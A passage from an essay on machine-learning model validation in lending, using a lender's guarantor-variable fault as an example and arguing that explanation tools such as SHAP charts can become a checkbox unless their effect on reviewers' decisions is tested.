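Retraining the model with checked and unchecked guarantors still in one column would have hidden the fault. By January 2026 the lender had one-year results for 870 loans with a checked guarantor, of which 44 had defaulted, and 130 with an unchecked guarantor, of which 14 had defaulted. The new term would have been about −0.80, which still passes the limit of −0.69 because the older loans far outnumber the recent ones.

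The lender instead split the column in two. The term was −0.94 for checked guarantors and −0.12 for unchecked ones. The second figure is based on only 14 defaults and could plausibly lie between about −0.8 and +0.5, so the lender stopped accepting unchecked guarantors. The new entry specifies a guarantor "whose income we have verified", and the website team must now consult the record before editing the form.

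The investigation was quick because the collections manager's objection was on file. It might have been unnecessary if the website team had known about the reopening rule in October.

### When explanation becomes a formality

A sceptic could reply that most organisations will complete the paperwork without thinking about it, and there is some evidence for this. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that senior staff had strongly promoted explainability, but the researchers found that it sometimes became just "a checkbox". Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that people often generate explanations and discard them without acting on them. In their survey, 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work.

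Regulation can make this worse. If a rule requires an explanation, a team can comply in minutes by producing a SHAP chart, without testing whether the chart is faithful. But explanations can become a formality even without regulation, since only 8.8% of the survey's respondents gave compliance as a goal. The US agencies have made their guidance voluntary, which removes one reason to produce empty documents but also one reason to do the check at all.

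An organisation can find out whether an explanation has changed a decision by having reviewers write down a provisional decision before they see the explanation and a final one afterwards. The credit-risk company in Bhatt's study already works in a suitable order, because decision-makers decide on overrides before anyone computes the Shapley values. It would only need to record how often the later review reversed an earlier judgement.

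A change of mind is not enough to show that an explanation helped, because reviewers may reconsider simply from looking twice, and they may change a good decision into a bad one. A fairer test would give some reviewers the explanation and others the same extra time without it, then use interventions to find out who was right.

Suppose a large bank does this for 60 models, 30 in each group. Reviewers change their decision on seven models with the explanation and on two without it. Follow-up tests show that five of the seven changes were correct, as was one of the two. The result favours explanations, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the explanations made no difference. The bank would need more reviews, or could add copies of its models with planted faults. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list it as an open question whether validation needs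 explanations at all.

A smaller organisation can check its own records for the evidence that first raised doubts about each model it rejected, restricted or repaired. The lender would find that an explanation first led it to check the loan files, but that a count of applicants and the collections manager's objection revealed the problem with the website form.
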